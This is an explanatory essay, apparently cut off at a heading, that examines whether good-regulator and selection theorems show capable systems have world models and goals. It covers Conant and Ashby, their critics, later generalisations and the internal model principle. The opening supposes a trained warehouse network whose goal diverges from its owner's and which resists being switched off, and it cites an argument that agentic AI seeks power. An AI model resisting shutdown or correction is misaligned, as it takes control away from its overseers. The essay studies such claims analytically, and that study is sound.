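# Good-regulator and selection theorems as evidence that capable systems have world models and goals

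## From good performance to goals: the inference and its terms

Good-regulator theorems and selection theorems are mathematical results about what a system must be like if it does its task well, or if some process has selected it for doing well. In cybernetics, the study of control and communication, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that a controller that is as successful and as simple as possible must mirror the structure of what it controls. Later theorems concern memory, betting and, most recently, general-purpose AI agents. AI safety researchers are interested in these theorems because they seem to support a much bigger conclusion, that capable machines will have models of the world and pursue goals.

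Suppose a company trains a neural network to run a warehouse. The network sends robots to shelves, reorders stock and routes parcels, and training keeps adjusting it to raise the share of orders that leave on time. Eventually nearly all of them do, even when a conveyor breaks or demand doubles. It is natural to conclude that the network must have some model of how stock and robots behave, and that it must have a goal, presumably getting orders out on time. This leads to the worry that its goal may differ from the company's, and that it may keep pursuing that goal when the company would like to switch it off.

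That reasoning has five steps.

1. Selection yields high performance. Many rounds of training leave a network that ships nearly every order on time.
2. High performance requires information about the environment. No network could do this without information about where the stock is and how the robots respond to commands.
3. The system holds that information as a model and uses it. Something inside the network works like a map or a simulation, and the network's choices depend on it.
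4. The model serves a goal of the system's own. The network picks actions because of where the model predicts they will lead.
5. That goal is broad, lasting and in conflict with ours. It reaches past this warehouse and this week, and gives the network a reason to resist correction.

Each step can hold while the next one fails. The network might store information about stock as thousands of separate reactions, without having a model. It might use a model only to carry out the instructions it is given, and have no goal once they stop. If it does have a goal of its own, that goal might be as small as clearing today's queue. Some arguments about catastrophic risk start near the end of the list. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk* reduces one of them to the premises that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic AI will seek power.

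### The vocabulary

The *environment* is whatever the system acts on and receives information from, which here means the shelves, robots, conveyors and incoming orders. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can face, for example "when shelf 12 drops below ten boxes, reorder with probability 0.9". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action *a* given the task *g* and the history *h* of the agent's past observations and actions.

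The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state of the environment, given the current state and the action taken. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple one, in which a language model agent on a grid moves to the neighbouring cell if that cell is open and stays in place if there is a wall. The transition function for the warehouse would contain entries such as "a robot sent down aisle 4 arrives within a minute with probability 0.97".

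*Regret* measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. In reinforcement learning, it is usually the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent actually collects. When an agent either achieves a goal or fails, it is convenient to measure regret as the fraction by which its success probability falls short of the best achievable. If the best possible policy ships an order on time with probability 0.95 and the trained network does so with probability 0.76, the network's regret is 1 − 0.76/0.95, or 0.2. *Selection* is any process that keeps or strengthens systems that score better. Examples include the evolution of bacteria, competition among firms, and the training of the warehouse network.

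A *world model*, finally, is information in a system from which one can predict how the environment will respond to actions. An example is whatever in the network would let an engineer work out that closing aisle 4 doubles the wait at the packing station. Zhu finds the term applied to learned simulators, to video generators and to systems that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a bare policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires less in one respect, since a network need only represent the current state of the world, without being able to work out what actions would do to it. The claim that capable agents have world models therefore means different things under different definitions.

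### Being a model, having a model, using a model

There is a further ambiguity in step 3, the claim that the system holds its information as a model and uses it.

A system *is* a model of its environment when its own structure or behaviour mirrors the environment's. A tide clock is a model of the tides because its hand goes round in step with them. Mathematically, the mirroring is a homomorphism, a map from the environment's states to the system's states that preserves how one state leads to the next, so the system behaves like a coarse-grained copy of the environment. *The Markov blankets of life* applies the idea to organisms: a creature that persists in an environment comes to embody that environment's regularities, over evolutionary time and over a lifetime, and so becomes a model of it.

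To *have* a model, a system needs internal states that stand for ways the environment might be. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take the contrast between being and having a model from Seth and Tsakiris. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, they define having a model in terms of an outside observer who assigns a belief about the environment to each of the system's internal states. The assignment counts as an interpretation only if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one justified by the old belief and the input. Another observer might assign different beliefs to the same machine, and the resulting model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, but they concede that "is a model" might have been the better label for their notion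 because the observer plays so large a part.

In a related but quite weak sense, a system has an *implicit world model* if one can compute a world model from its policy, whether or not any part of the system stores or consults that model. For example, an investigator might work out how often aisle 4 jams by recording exactly when the warehouse network stops sending robots down it, even though the network itself may contain no explicit estimate of the jam rate.

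*Using* a model takes more than storing one. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. He possesses its information in some sense, but not in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Li and colleagues make this distinction experimentally testable. They split a network into an early part, which turns the input into internal activations, and a later part, which turns the activations into an output. By their definition, the network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world from the activations. For a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, that state might be the robot's position on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can read the same state directly from the camera image or from the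 motor commands.

Even a model that passes both tests may go unused. The activations could fall into two blocks, with the model in one and the later part of the network reading only the other. To show that the network uses the model, an experimenter has to change the model and see whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the writer's sentiment, and the network wrote negative continuations when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

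On this account, accuracy alone doesn't show that a system has a model. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. This is a choice of definition, and other researchers define world models by behaviour.

### Two kinds of goal-directedness

The distinction between behaviour and internals also applies to goals. *Behavioural goal-directedness* means acting in ways that are well predicted by assuming the system pursues some outcome. In MacDermott and colleagues' formal version, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) to the extent that assuming it optimises that score predicts the decision well. By this measure, a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze is more goal-directed towards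 reaching it than one that wanders at random. This definition is the main target of Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

*Structural goal-directedness* is a claim about mechanism, namely that the system contains a represented goal and a process that chooses actions by their predicted effect on that goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a goal is a mental state that steers behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it. For example, someone who aims to run the Boston marathon goes out to practise, and someone who also aims to avoid injury still practises but lengthens the runs only gradually. The paper adds that combining two goals and then acting on the result differs from combining the two behaviours. A rat that has learned one route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another route to the big cheese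 and a small pink one, cannot in general combine the routes into the best path to all three.

A thermostat is the standard hard case. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observes that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent that will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. So it has some behavioural goal-directedness. Structurally, a simple thermostat is just a setting and a switch, with no process that forecasts what the boiler will do and compares alternatives. Dennett adds that the same control mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so even the content of its supposed desire depends on what it is connected to. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" to separate such devices from animals. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues,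 and no single physiological explanation covers them all, so the description "it wants food" unifies behaviour that would otherwise need several explanations.

Dennett noted in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code, and that an opponent did better to ask which move was most rational given the aims of chess. A program that is best predicted this way has goals of the behavioural kind. A classical chess program also has goals of the structural kind, since it stores the position, generates legal moves, follows the replies several moves deep, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. But suppose a huge table listed the move this program would make in every position. Nobody could tell the two apart by playing against them, yet the table would contain no search and no scores.

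Behaviour can also fail to show *which* goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and point out that in a maze with no cheese, random wandering looks the same as pursuit. In an experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a language model always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way, which is consistent with both aiming for the goal square and being attracted to keys. When they removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. They also note that a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with a different goal may behave well because good behaviour currently serves that goal.

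Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, and they also find problems with methods that examine a system's internals. Dennett thinks we can choose whether to predict a system's behaviour by attributing goals to it, but how well those predictions work is an objective fact. He also thinks behaviour constrains a system's internals more than the example of a simple thermostat suggests. Suppose the thermostat could also see shivering occupants, infer that it is cold from being in Winnipeg in December, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition requires more internal machinery and leaves fewer other jobs that the same machinery could do.

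### Selection theorems

Dennett's thermostat suggests a general rule about which internal structures go with which competences. In 2021, John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed looking for theorems that state such rules. He was motivated partly by biology, as he explains in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bacterium *E. coli* keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and tumbles in a random new direction when the concentration falls. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but they model the cell as a dynamical system, and nobody has a way to derive the goals and world models in that description from the equations.

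In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth defines a selection theorem as a result about which "agent type signatures" selection will favour in some broad class of environments. The term comes from programming, where a type signature states the types of a function's inputs and outputs. An agent's type signature has three parts: its components (perhaps a utility function and a probability distribution), the inputs and outputs that connect those components to each other and to the environment, and its embedding, which is how the abstract components relate to the physical system that implements them. A selection theorem normally assumes some of the signature and derives the rest. It may just describe the best strategies, or most of the good ones, without any explicit role for selection.

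A follow-up post, *Some existing selection theorems*, explains how such a result leads to a prediction. Typically the theorem shows that any strategy without a certain form is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy beats it. Selection should then produce that form, at least approximately, if the space of strategies is rich enough, the selection process can find the better strategy, and the theorem's assumptions fit that process. The link between step 1 and the later steps depends heavily on these three conditions.

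Wentworth lists the good regulator theorem among the existing examples, along with coherence theorems, which connect avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility. He writes in the same post that the existing theorems have "various holes". In the interview he describes a case he got stuck on. An ideal financial market offers no way to extract free money, so by the coherence theorems it should behave as though it maximised a utility function. But it does not have to, because the trades it will accept can depend on how wealth has moved between traders. *Selection Theorems* presents as an open question whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal architecture.

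### Sufficient or necessary

Interpreting any theorem of this kind also requires distinguishing whether a world model is sufficient for good performance from whether it is necessary. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes an agent with two parts: a large network that learns to predict a game environment without being given any task, and a small controller that learns to act using the large network's output. The controller could be very simple and still solve the task. This is evidence that a world model is sufficient for good performance, given a suitable controller, but it does not show whether an agent could do as well without a world model.

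A sufficiency result, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's, shows that at least one system with a model keeps its regret below some small threshold. A necessity result shows that every system in some class that keeps its regret below the threshold has a model. One working agent with a model is enough to establish sufficiency, but necessity can't be established by adding more examples. Conant and Ashby wrote that engineers before 1970 regarded making a model as one of many ways to build a regulator, and they sought to show that it was necessary. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks the same kind of question about agents that act under uncertainty. Virgo and colleagues, however, report that artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

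There are two usual ways to prove necessity. One is to show that any system lacking the relevant information must do badly on at least one task in the class. The other is to give a procedure that computes a model from the behaviour of any system whose regret is low enough. Because this procedure extracts an implicit world model, it gives more direct evidence that the system has a model than that it uses one. Both kinds of proof depend heavily on which systems and tasks the theorem covers. For example, if the warehouse received exactly the same orders every day and nothing ever broke, a system that replayed one good day's commands each morning would have zero regret.

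## The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby

By 1970 engineers were modelling almost everything they hoped to control. Roger Conant, an engineer, and Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, mention the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. But a project's sponsor might still decide that some other method would do, and that the modelling had been a waste of time. Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that it was not, so that someone who had to control the traffic at an airport could confidently start by building a model of it.

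Conant and Ashby also had a bigger hope, that the theorem would give the study of the brain a standard to measure against. Scientists had often suggested that the brain builds models of its environment, but only as a possibility. If regulation requires a model, and the brain is a regulator that keeps its owner alive, then the brain must build models, and neurophysiologists know what to look for. Conant and Ashby compared this to the study of the heart, where hydraulic engineers can measure how efficiently a heart pumps because they know what a pump ought to do.

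In their discussion, Conant and Ashby also anticipated selection theorems by half a century. They wrote that successful regulation implies a sufficiently similar model, whether somebody built it on purpose or it developed as the regulator improved.

### Systems, regulators and entropy

The theorem concerns three variables: the state of the system S, the regulator's action R and the outcome Z. In one of the paper's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S is the state of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. The action and state together determine the outcome through a function ψ, so Z = ψ(R,S). The states occur with fixed probabilities p(S). The regulator is a policy, written as a conditional distribution p(R|S).

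Conant and Ashby considered judging success by whether the outcome always falls in some set of good outcomes, or by whether its root-mean-square value on a numerical scale is small enough. They chose entropy instead because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy is the average surprise:

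H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 bits, one that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, a fair coin has 1, and a fair four-sided die has 2. In the paper's sense, a regulator is *optimal* if its policy makes H(Z) as small as the system allows.

### The proof

The proof relies on the fact that moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers the entropy H. Let outcomes a and b have probabilities p_a ≥ p_b, and move a small amount δ from b to a. The derivative of H with respect to δ is log₂[(p_b − δ)/(p_a + δ)], which is negative because the numerator is smaller than the denominator.

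Conant and Ashby use this fact to prove the lemma that an optimal regulator never lets one system state lead to two different outcomes. Suppose a regulator in state s sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome a, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome b. Changing its policy in s alone, so that it takes the action leading to whichever of a and b is likelier overall more often and the other less often, lowers H(Z). The original regulator was therefore not optimal.

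The lemma still allows a regulator to choose at random in state s, but only between actions that lead to the same outcome. This randomness doesn't affect H(Z), so the regulator can always take the same one of those actions instead. Conant and Ashby count the regulator as simpler without this unnecessary randomness. Removing all of it leaves exactly one action for each state, so there is a function h from S to R such that the regulator always takes action h(s) in state s.

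That is the entire theorem: the simplest optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state.

A greenhouse illustrates the steps. The weather is cold, mild or hot, each with probability 1/3, the same probabilities that *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (Harwood, 2024) uses for an abstract three-state system. The regulator can run a heater, do nothing, or run a cooler. The cooler never brings the air below the right temperature, so it has no effect in mild weather.

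| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | right | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | right | right |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | right |

Suppose the regulator does nothing in mild weather, runs the cooler in hot weather, and tosses a fair coin in cold weather to decide whether to run the heater. The greenhouse is then at the right temperature with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 5/6 × 0.263 + 1/6 × 2.585, or about 0.65 bits. The lemma implies that this regulator is not optimal, because cold weather leads to two outcomes. The right temperature is the more likely outcome overall, so running the heater whenever it is cold improves the regulator. The temperature is then always right and the entropy is 0.

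Suppose the repaired regulator tosses a coin in mild weather to choose between doing nothing and running the cooler. The entropy is still 0, and only the simplicity requirement rules this regulator out. Two deterministic policies remain. The first uses a different action for each kind of weather, so somebody who saw only its actions could always work out the weather, gaining log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of information. The second runs the heater in the cold and the cooler otherwise. Its actions do not distinguish mild weather from hot and carry only 0.92 bits. Both are simplest optimal regulators by the paper's standard, so the theorem does not determine how much an optimal regulator's behaviour reveals about the system.

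### An optimal regulator that ignores the system

A regulator can meet every condition of the theorem even though its action carries 0 bits about the weather. This happens if the same heater and a stronger cooler are put in a deep wine cellar that the weather doesn't affect. The heater always makes the cellar too hot, the cooler always makes it too cold, and doing nothing always leaves it right, so the optimal policy is to do nothing in every state. H(Z) is then 0, there is no randomness, and R is a deterministic function of S, since a constant function is a function.

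In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani gives a similar example about golf. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but no one would call it a model of that location. Every action works in the golf example, but the same problem arises in the cellar example, where two of the three actions fail.

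A defender could reply that the cellar regulator models exactly as much as its task requires, which is nothing. That reply is consistent, but under it, knowing that a system is a good regulator gives no reason to expect any information inside it, and the theorem was supposed to give such a reason.

Whether a regulator needs information about S depends on ψ. In the greenhouse, no single action works in all weather. A regulator that knew nothing about the weather could do no better than 0.92 bits of entropy, by always running the heater or always running the cooler, so reaching zero entropy requires information about S. This follows from the table, not from Conant and Ashby's proof, which never compares an informed regulator with an uninformed one.

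### Five assumptions

The regulator's policy is a distribution over actions given S, so the proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's exact state. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby's paper begins with a different problem, in which a disturbance affects the system and the regulator receives information about the disturbance. With S as the direct input, a regulator that copies its input to its output would count as a model. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby meant the regulator to receive some other input X that determines S. The proof works for that case too, and the theorem then has a little more content. If the greenhouse regulator receives weather reports, and "frost" and "sleet" both mean cold, the simplest optimal regulator must treat the two reports alike. It behaves *as if* it first worked out S and then chose an action,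 but a long list that pairs reports with actions would behave the same way. An ordinary room thermostat fits neither version, because it measures the room temperature, which is the outcome.

The choice is also one-shot: a state occurs, the regulator acts, and an outcome follows. Conant and Ashby note that the variables may include earlier events, so S could be a whole history. Even so, the action does not affect which state comes next, and there is no transition function for the regulator to know. The word "model" therefore means considerably less than it might suggest. The paper discusses a stronger notion, a homomorphism between machines, but the theorem uses a weaker relation that ignores internal states and only requires R to be some function of S. That function does not predict the effects of actions. Someone who knew that the greenhouse regulator runs the heater when it is cold, nothing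 when it is mild and the cooler when it is hot still could not say what effect the heater would have on a hot day.

The theorem also requires exact optimality, because its proof covers only regulators that achieve the minimum H(Z). Suppose the greenhouse regulator fails to run the heater on 1% of cold days. The outcome is then wrong once in 300 days and H(Z) is about 0.03 bits. Most people would call this excellent regulation, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. The paper gives no bound on how far from deterministic a regulator can be if it is within a given number of bits of the minimum. This matters a good deal for the argument from selection, since trained networks and evolved animals are at best near an optimum.

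Simplicity here means only the absence of randomness. A table with a million arbitrary entries is just as simple, in this sense, as a regulator that always does the same thing. Thobani also doubts that the noiseless regulator is the simplest to build, because removing noise may take extra work. A more demanding standard of simplicity would not support the title's claim either. If the simplest regulator were the one whose actions carried the least information about S, the greenhouse regulator that treats mild and hot weather alike would be the simplest, and pressure for simplicity would remove information about S.

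The remaining assumption is that low entropy is good. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, and such a thermostat meets the criterion perfectly. The criterion can even rank the worse regulator higher. Suppose the greenhouse has a much stronger heater, which makes it too hot even in cold weather, so that no regulator can reach the right temperature on cold days. A sensible regulator still gets the temperature right in mild and hot weather, which is two-thirds of the time, and its entropy is 0.92 bits. A regulator that runs the heater constantly makes the greenhouse too hot every day, and its entropy is 0. By the paper's definition the second regulator is optimal, even though it ignores the weather.

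Thobani suggests a charitable reading, in which the hard part of regulation is keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and where that range should lie is a matter of choice. Replacing entropy with expected utility, the average score of the outcomes, avoids the problem of the overheated greenhouse but makes the theorem even less surprising. In every state at least one action has the highest expected score, so a regulator loses nothing by always taking that action in that state. Any such problem therefore has a deterministic best policy, which nobody would normally call a discovery about models.

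### The title and the theorem

The title refers to every good regulator. The abstract covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, but it states that these must be "isomorphic" with the system. In ordinary mathematical usage, an isomorphism lets one recover each side from the other, but the function h can send many states, or even all of them, to one action. The abstract also includes a corollary about how the brain must learn, although the theorem does not involve learning.

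Conant and Ashby considered several possible definitions of a model, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They admitted that one could make "practically any assertion one likes" true by adjusting the definitions, and gave their own title as an example, but they still thought their chosen case was worth stating.

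Later readers have mostly criticized the paper harshly. The mathematician John Baez tried to work through it in 2016 but got stuck because it uses basic notation in non-standard ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He instead stated his own guess at the theorem's core. Wentworth says the paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He writes that its claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. Harwood is less critical of the mathematics, but he agreed in a discussion of his 2024 explainer that the theorem has nothing to do with modelling.

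Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach the same verdict in *General agents contain world models*, where they also prove a theorem of their own. In their view, the 1970 proof shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Since that policy could assign the same action to every state, they do not regard it as meaningful evidence of a model. Li and colleagues credit Conant and Ashby's paper with inspiring their use of isomorphism, but think its premises are very unlikely to hold for neural networks in practice.

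Conant and Ashby's best defence is that they stated the main qualification themselves. Directly after the proof, they write that not all optimal regulators are models of what they regulate, and that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. They qualify their claim about the brain too, adding "if it conforms to the qualifications given". Virgo and colleagues object that the theorem covers only some good regulators, but Conant and Ashby had already made that point, although their paper's title contradicts it.

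This defence works against the charge that Conant and Ashby hid the gap between "every" and "the simplest", but it does not help with the constant regulator, which is not unnecessarily complex. Thobani adds that the argument begins with an arbitrary good regulator and shows how to turn it into a deterministic one that is just as good. It therefore establishes that *some* good regulator is a function of S, and going further requires the disputed definition of simplicity. Conant and Ashby end their discussion of the brain by saying that it "must" model its environment, but they give no evidence that brains are optimal in the required sense or free of surplus noise.

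Researchers have nevertheless long cited the theorem as proof of the claim in the paper's title, and Thobani collects cases from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. Seligman and colleagues, for example, used it in 2013 to argue that the brain needs internal models, by which they meant representations that can simulate possible futures. The greenhouse regulator has no such representations. Some critics of strong claims about AI also accept the title's claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an argument from the theorem to machine consciousness, on the ground that a thermostat has a model in the relevant sense and nobody thinks it is conscious. But the paper grants "entirely" that regulation requires an internal model, which Conant and Ashby did not prove.

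### Attempts to do better

Some of the assumptions are easy to drop. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) covers a regulator that receives an observation X and has only partial information about S. The outcome may also depend on chance, even given the state and the action. For each observation, Bayes' rule gives a *posterior* distribution p(S|X) over the state. Harwood proves that a regulator with minimal outcome entropy and no unnecessary randomness must choose its action as a deterministic function of this posterior. If the greenhouse regulator sees only forecasts, and a frost warning and a snow warning both mean a 90% chance of cold and a 10% chance of mild weather, it must respond to both in the same way.

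The proof replaces the step of moving probability between two outcomes with a more general property of entropy, concavity. Suppose that after some observation the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1 − q, and that it always takes one of the two. Its overall outcome distribution is then a mixture, qA + (1 − q)B, where A and B are the distributions it would get by always taking r₁ or always taking r₂ after that observation. By concavity,

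H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B)

and the inequality is strict if A and B differ and q is neither 0 nor 1. The right-hand side is an average, so at least one of H(A) and H(B) is no larger than it. At least one of the two pure choices therefore beats the mixture, unless A and B are the same, and in that case the randomness is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to two observations with equal posteriors, because a regulator that responds to them differently is in effect randomising within a single situation. Wentworth had proved the analogous result for expected utility but was unsure whether it held for entropy, where the best action after one observation can depend on what the regulator does after others. Harwood shows that this is no obstacle, and also drops a simplifying assumption of the 1970 proof, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

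Harwood stresses that all these theorems are behavioural. They relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs, and imply only that its internal structure is compatible with that behaviour. A regulator can therefore be a function of the posterior without ever computing it, although a function of the posterior sounds much more like a model than a function of S does, since a careful reasoner would compute a posterior. Harwood also acknowledges that the regulator can still be constant. Wentworth's own repair does require a regulator to store the posterior, but it needs extra conditions about memory and changing tasks.

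*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) measures regulation by compression. It treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, and defines the complexity of a string as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Δ is the number of bits by which the world's output is less complex with the regulator on than with it off. Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world's program. The number of bits saved is the mutual information M between the two programs. If every program has a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length, then the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ), where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes a small M exponentially unlikely.

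The constant regulator appears to be a problem for this result as well. Suppose a world prints a long string of noise unless a switch is on, in which case it prints zeros, and a regulator simply holds the switch on. Δ is then very large and M is close to zero. The bound gives this pair a tiny probability, but every pair with such a large Δ is improbable, because a world that prints complicated noise when left alone needs a long program. Ruffini mentions a sharper bound with an additional factor of 2^(−K(R)), which penalises long regulators. Since M cannot exceed K(R), apart from small correction terms, this penalty cancels any increase in the bound from a regulator carrying more information about the world.

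Virgo and colleagues accept the trivial cases and redefine "model". In their version, an agent and its environment influence each other over many time steps, and an observer specifies which joint states are good, for instance those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside it. This definition does not involve entropy, optimality or simplicity. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret the internal states of every such regulator as beliefs about the environment, even when the regulator reacts to the quantity it controls. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how they account for the artificial creatures that seem to have no model.

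## Feedback control and the internal model principle

Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the state of the system and acts before there is an outcome. Most regulators that engineers build instead measure the outcome, compare it with a target and correct the difference. In a toilet cistern, a float sinks with the water level and opens the inlet valve, then rises as the tank refills and shuts the valve. It works equally well whether the water left in a flush or through a slow leak. The governor on an old steam engine regulates speed in a similar way, with a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close the throttle through a linkage.

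It is hard to find a model in either device. *Feedback Control without Information Processing* uses them to examine whether feedback control has to involve information processing, and philosophers disagree about whether the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Some feedback controllers do need a model, however, so feedback is not a general way to regulate something without modelling it. This follows from the internal model principle, a theorem that the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Ruffini describes it as the rigorous result that takes the place of the good regulator theorem in modern control theory.

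### A room with a sunny window

Let y be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature, so the target is y = 0. Left alone, the room drifts back to the target. Sunlight through a window warms it at a rate d, and a heat pump adds heat at a rate u, or removes it if u is negative:

dy/dt = −y + u + d

Suppose d = 1. With the heat pump off, dy/dt = 0 at y = 1, so the room settles one degree too warm.

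*Proportional* control responds to the present error. With a gain of 9, u = −9y, so dy/dt = −10y + 1 and the room settles at y = 0.1. This error can't disappear, because at y = 0 the heat pump would be off and the sun would warm the room again. A gain of 99 would still leave an error of 0.01.

*Integral* control responds to the error added up over time. Let z be the running total, so that dz/dt = y, and let u = −z. The room and the controller can both be at rest only if z is constant, which means y = 0. The heat pump must then exactly cancel the sun, so u = −1 and z = 1. The system does settle there, since eliminating z gives y″ + y′ + y = 0, whose solutions are decaying oscillations. Boyd's *Integral action* works through a similar example with a heated plate and notes that industry very widely uses controllers that combine the proportional and integral terms.

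The stored total z has settled at the size of the disturbance, although no sensor measured the sunlight. The reason is general. Once the error stays at zero, the controller's only input is the same however strong the sunlight is, yet the heat pump still has to remove exactly one unit of heat. That number has to come from the controller's own state, which must hold its value while the input is zero. If the sunlight had a strength of 2, the resting state would have to be z = 2, and the controller needs a different resting state for every strength it can cancel. The sunlight obeys dd/dt = 0, and the controller, once on target, obeys dz/dt = 0. In this sense, the controller contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

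The copy contains only one number, which stays constant. Sunlight of strength 3 together with a draught of strength −2 would also give z = 1. Nothing in the controller indicates when the sun will set, and z starts to fall only after the room gets too cold.

The variable z measures the effort needed to cancel the disturbance, not the disturbance itself. This fits *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an internal model of the input that holds the error at zero. Suppose the heat pump wears out and delivers only 80% of the heat it should, so that dy/dt = −y + 0.8u + d. The error still goes to zero, but z now settles at 1.25. Someone who read z = 1.25 without knowing the condition of the heat pump could not work out how strong the sun was, or what running the heat pump at full power would do to the room. If a world model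 has to contain enough information to predict how the environment responds to actions, z is not a world model.

### The principle

Control theorists call the source of disturbances the *exosystem* and the thing under control the *plant*. The internal model principle applies to controllers that drive the error to exactly zero for a class of disturbances, and keep doing so when the plant's parameters shift slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the variable it regulates, and its feedback path must contain what Francis and Wonham call "a suitably reduplicated model" of the exosystem's dynamics. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, splits this into two assertions. The first is that error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model. The second is that perfect regulation that persists when the parameters change implies both error feedback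 and an internal model.

The room example shows what each condition contributes. The table gives the error that remains in the long run, or the largest error in each cycle if the disturbance keeps varying.

| Controller | d = 1 | d = 1, worn heat pump | d = sin t |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Proportional, u = −9y | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Light sensor, u = −d | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Integral, u = −z | 0 | 0 | 1 |

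The controller with a light sensor measures the disturbance directly and cancels it. It stores nothing and has no error until the heat pump wears out, which is why the principle requires regulation to persist when parameters shift. The integral controller meets this condition. Boyd shows that even a large change in the plant's steady-state gain does not affect where such a system settles, provided it remains stable.

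The integral controller, however, does worse than no controller against a disturbance that varies as sin t, because it has a copy of the wrong dynamics. To remove this error robustly, a controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period as the disturbance. *Output regulation and internal model principle* combines the two cases in a task where the output must follow a sine wave despite an unknown constant disturbance. A robust controller would then need both an integrator and an oscillator. So the internal model becomes richer as the class of disturbances does.

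The proportional controller has no stored state, and its error never exceeds 0.12 in any column. The principle does not apply to it because its error is never exactly zero. A very good regulator can therefore lack an internal model, and selection for good performance would probably not eliminate it if an error of 0.1 degrees did no harm.

Bin and colleagues write that researchers now treat the principle as a template for many theorems. Engineers use it to design controllers, and biologists use it to decide what to look for in organisms. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, can find food only because it adapts when the concentration of an attractant jumps to a new level and stays there. If the adaptation is exact, the principle gives biologists reason to look for a chemical quantity in the cell that works like an integrator. Conant and Ashby hoped to do something similar for the brain, on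 a larger scale.

### What the proof needs

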